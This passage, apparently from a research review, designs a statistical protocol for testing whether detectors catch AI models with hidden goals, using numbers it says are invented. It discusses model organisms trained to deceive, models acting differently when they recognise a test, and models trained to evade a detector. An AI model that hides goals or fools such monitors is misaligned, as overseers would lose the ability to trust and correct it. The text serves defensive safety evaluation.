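Suppose a developer wants to use a detector to screen new models for hidden goals before release. The claim to test is that, in model families not used to develop the detector, it flags more than 70% of models with a hidden goal and fewer than 30% of models without one. All numbers in this example are invented.

The developer builds the detector on four model families. An outside tester then takes eight other families, each from a different developer, and trains five models with hidden goals from each family. None of these goals or training methods were used to build the detector. For each of the 40 models, the tester also trains a control from the same base model, with the same amount and format of training but no hidden goal.

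All 80 models answer the same 500 prompts, 100 from each of five tasks. The detector averages its scores over each model's 500 answers and gives one verdict per model, so the test has only 80 cases even though it involves 40,000 answers.

Models from one family resemble each other. If the correlation between their verdicts is 0.2, the design effect reduces each group of 40 to about 40/(1 + 4 × 0.2), or 22 independent cases. A detector that catches only 70% of such models would have a 2.1% chance of catching at least 20 of 22, and a 6.8% chance of catching at least 19. To keep the risk of wrongly passing it below 5%, the tester has to require at least 20 of 22, or 91%, which means at least 37 of the original 40. By the same calculation, the detector can raise at most three false alarms on the twins.

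The tester fixes these pass marks in advance:

- The detector flags at least 37 of the 40 models with a hidden goal.
- It flags at most 3 of the 40 twins.
- It catches at least three of the five models with a goal in every family.
- It is right about at least ten more of the 80 models than the best text classifier.
- Its AUROC is higher than that of 95% of directions trained on shuffled labels.

The rule about families matters when the detector catches exactly 37 models. The detector passes if the three models it misses are in different families, but fails if they are all in one family, because it has then missed most of that family.

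Suppose the detector catches 38 of the 40 models with hidden goals and wrongly flags two of their 40 twins, with both misses in the same family. The best text classifier is right about 61 of the 80 models, and the detector beats 99% of the shuffled-label directions. The detector passes, with an estimated detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. However, the test supports only the original claim that the detector catches more than 70% of models with hidden goals and flags fewer than 30% of those without. If one new model in 20 had a hidden goal, half of the flagged models would have one at the estimated rates, but only about 11% would at the limits of the claim.

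The test is hard to pass. If errors on the two groups are independent, a detector with true rates of 95% and 5% would meet the first two pass marks about 82% of the time, and one with rates of 90% and 10% would meet them only about 38% of the time, so failing doesn't prove that a detector is useless. The result also depends on the assumed correlation of 0.2. If the correlation were 0.5, each group of 40 would count as about 13 independent cases, and only a perfect score would pass. Adding new model families would help more than training more models in the same eight families.

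### Cost

A large developer can afford to fine-tune eighty models, especially with methods such as LoRA that need less compute. Checking that each model really has its hidden goal, and that its twin doesn't, takes more skilled work than the fine-tuning. A developer who revises the detector after seeing the results also needs new models for the next test.

Many detectors don't need the full protocol, which is for hidden goals and other properties that nobody can label in the new model. Alpman and Altun found that a probe moved from another model did about as well as a new probe trained on 4 to 57 labelled examples, depending on the task. They recommend retraining whenever the original texts are available. For harmful requests and similar properties of a prompt, a developer can therefore train a new probe for each model and test it there.

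The easiest checks should come first. Comparing a probe with a text classifier and with directions trained on shuffled labels requires no new models, and many probes will fail these comparisons.

### The missing test case

The most serious objection to any such protocol is that no test set includes the misalignment that matters most, a capable model hiding a goal it developed in ordinary training. Yamashita and colleagues could test their marker on people who had depression, but AI researchers don't yet have a model known to be misaligned in this way. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently check whether a detector built on simpler cases would work on such a model, though they don't claim it would fail. They add that a developer would need evidence before taking a costly step such as pausing deployment.

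They consider several ways around the problem and find none sufficient. Written reasoning can provide clear labels, but it leaves out models that deceive without writing about it. Model organisms fine-tuned to deceive may have learned a reflex. Deception that arises without deliberate training is more realistic, but researchers often struggle to tell it from a mistake or a habit. The political falsehoods in *Telling FIBS* are a partial answer, since they came from ordinary development and have fairly clear labels, but repeating an official position is very different from concealing a plan.

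Cooney and colleagues suggest a contest in which one team trains models to lie and another tries to catch them. They also set out how a developer could use the results to support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% probability that this model believes it has a goal to copy itself". Besides the measured miss rate, the developer would have to show that the model did not behave differently because it recognised the test, and that the test models were at least as hard to catch as the real one. The second condition is especially difficult to meet because smaller teams can't match the computing power behind a frontier model. Letting the first team train its models directly against the detector would make the test harder, but nobody knows whether it would be hard enough.

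Even a failed test is not conclusive, since a detector could miss trained reflexes and still catch strategic deception, as Smith and colleagues point out. But a developer has no good reason to trust a detector that fails on every known case. If a detector passes on new model families and new methods, its alarms are reliable enough to justify an investigation. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence and should not be enough to clear a model for release.
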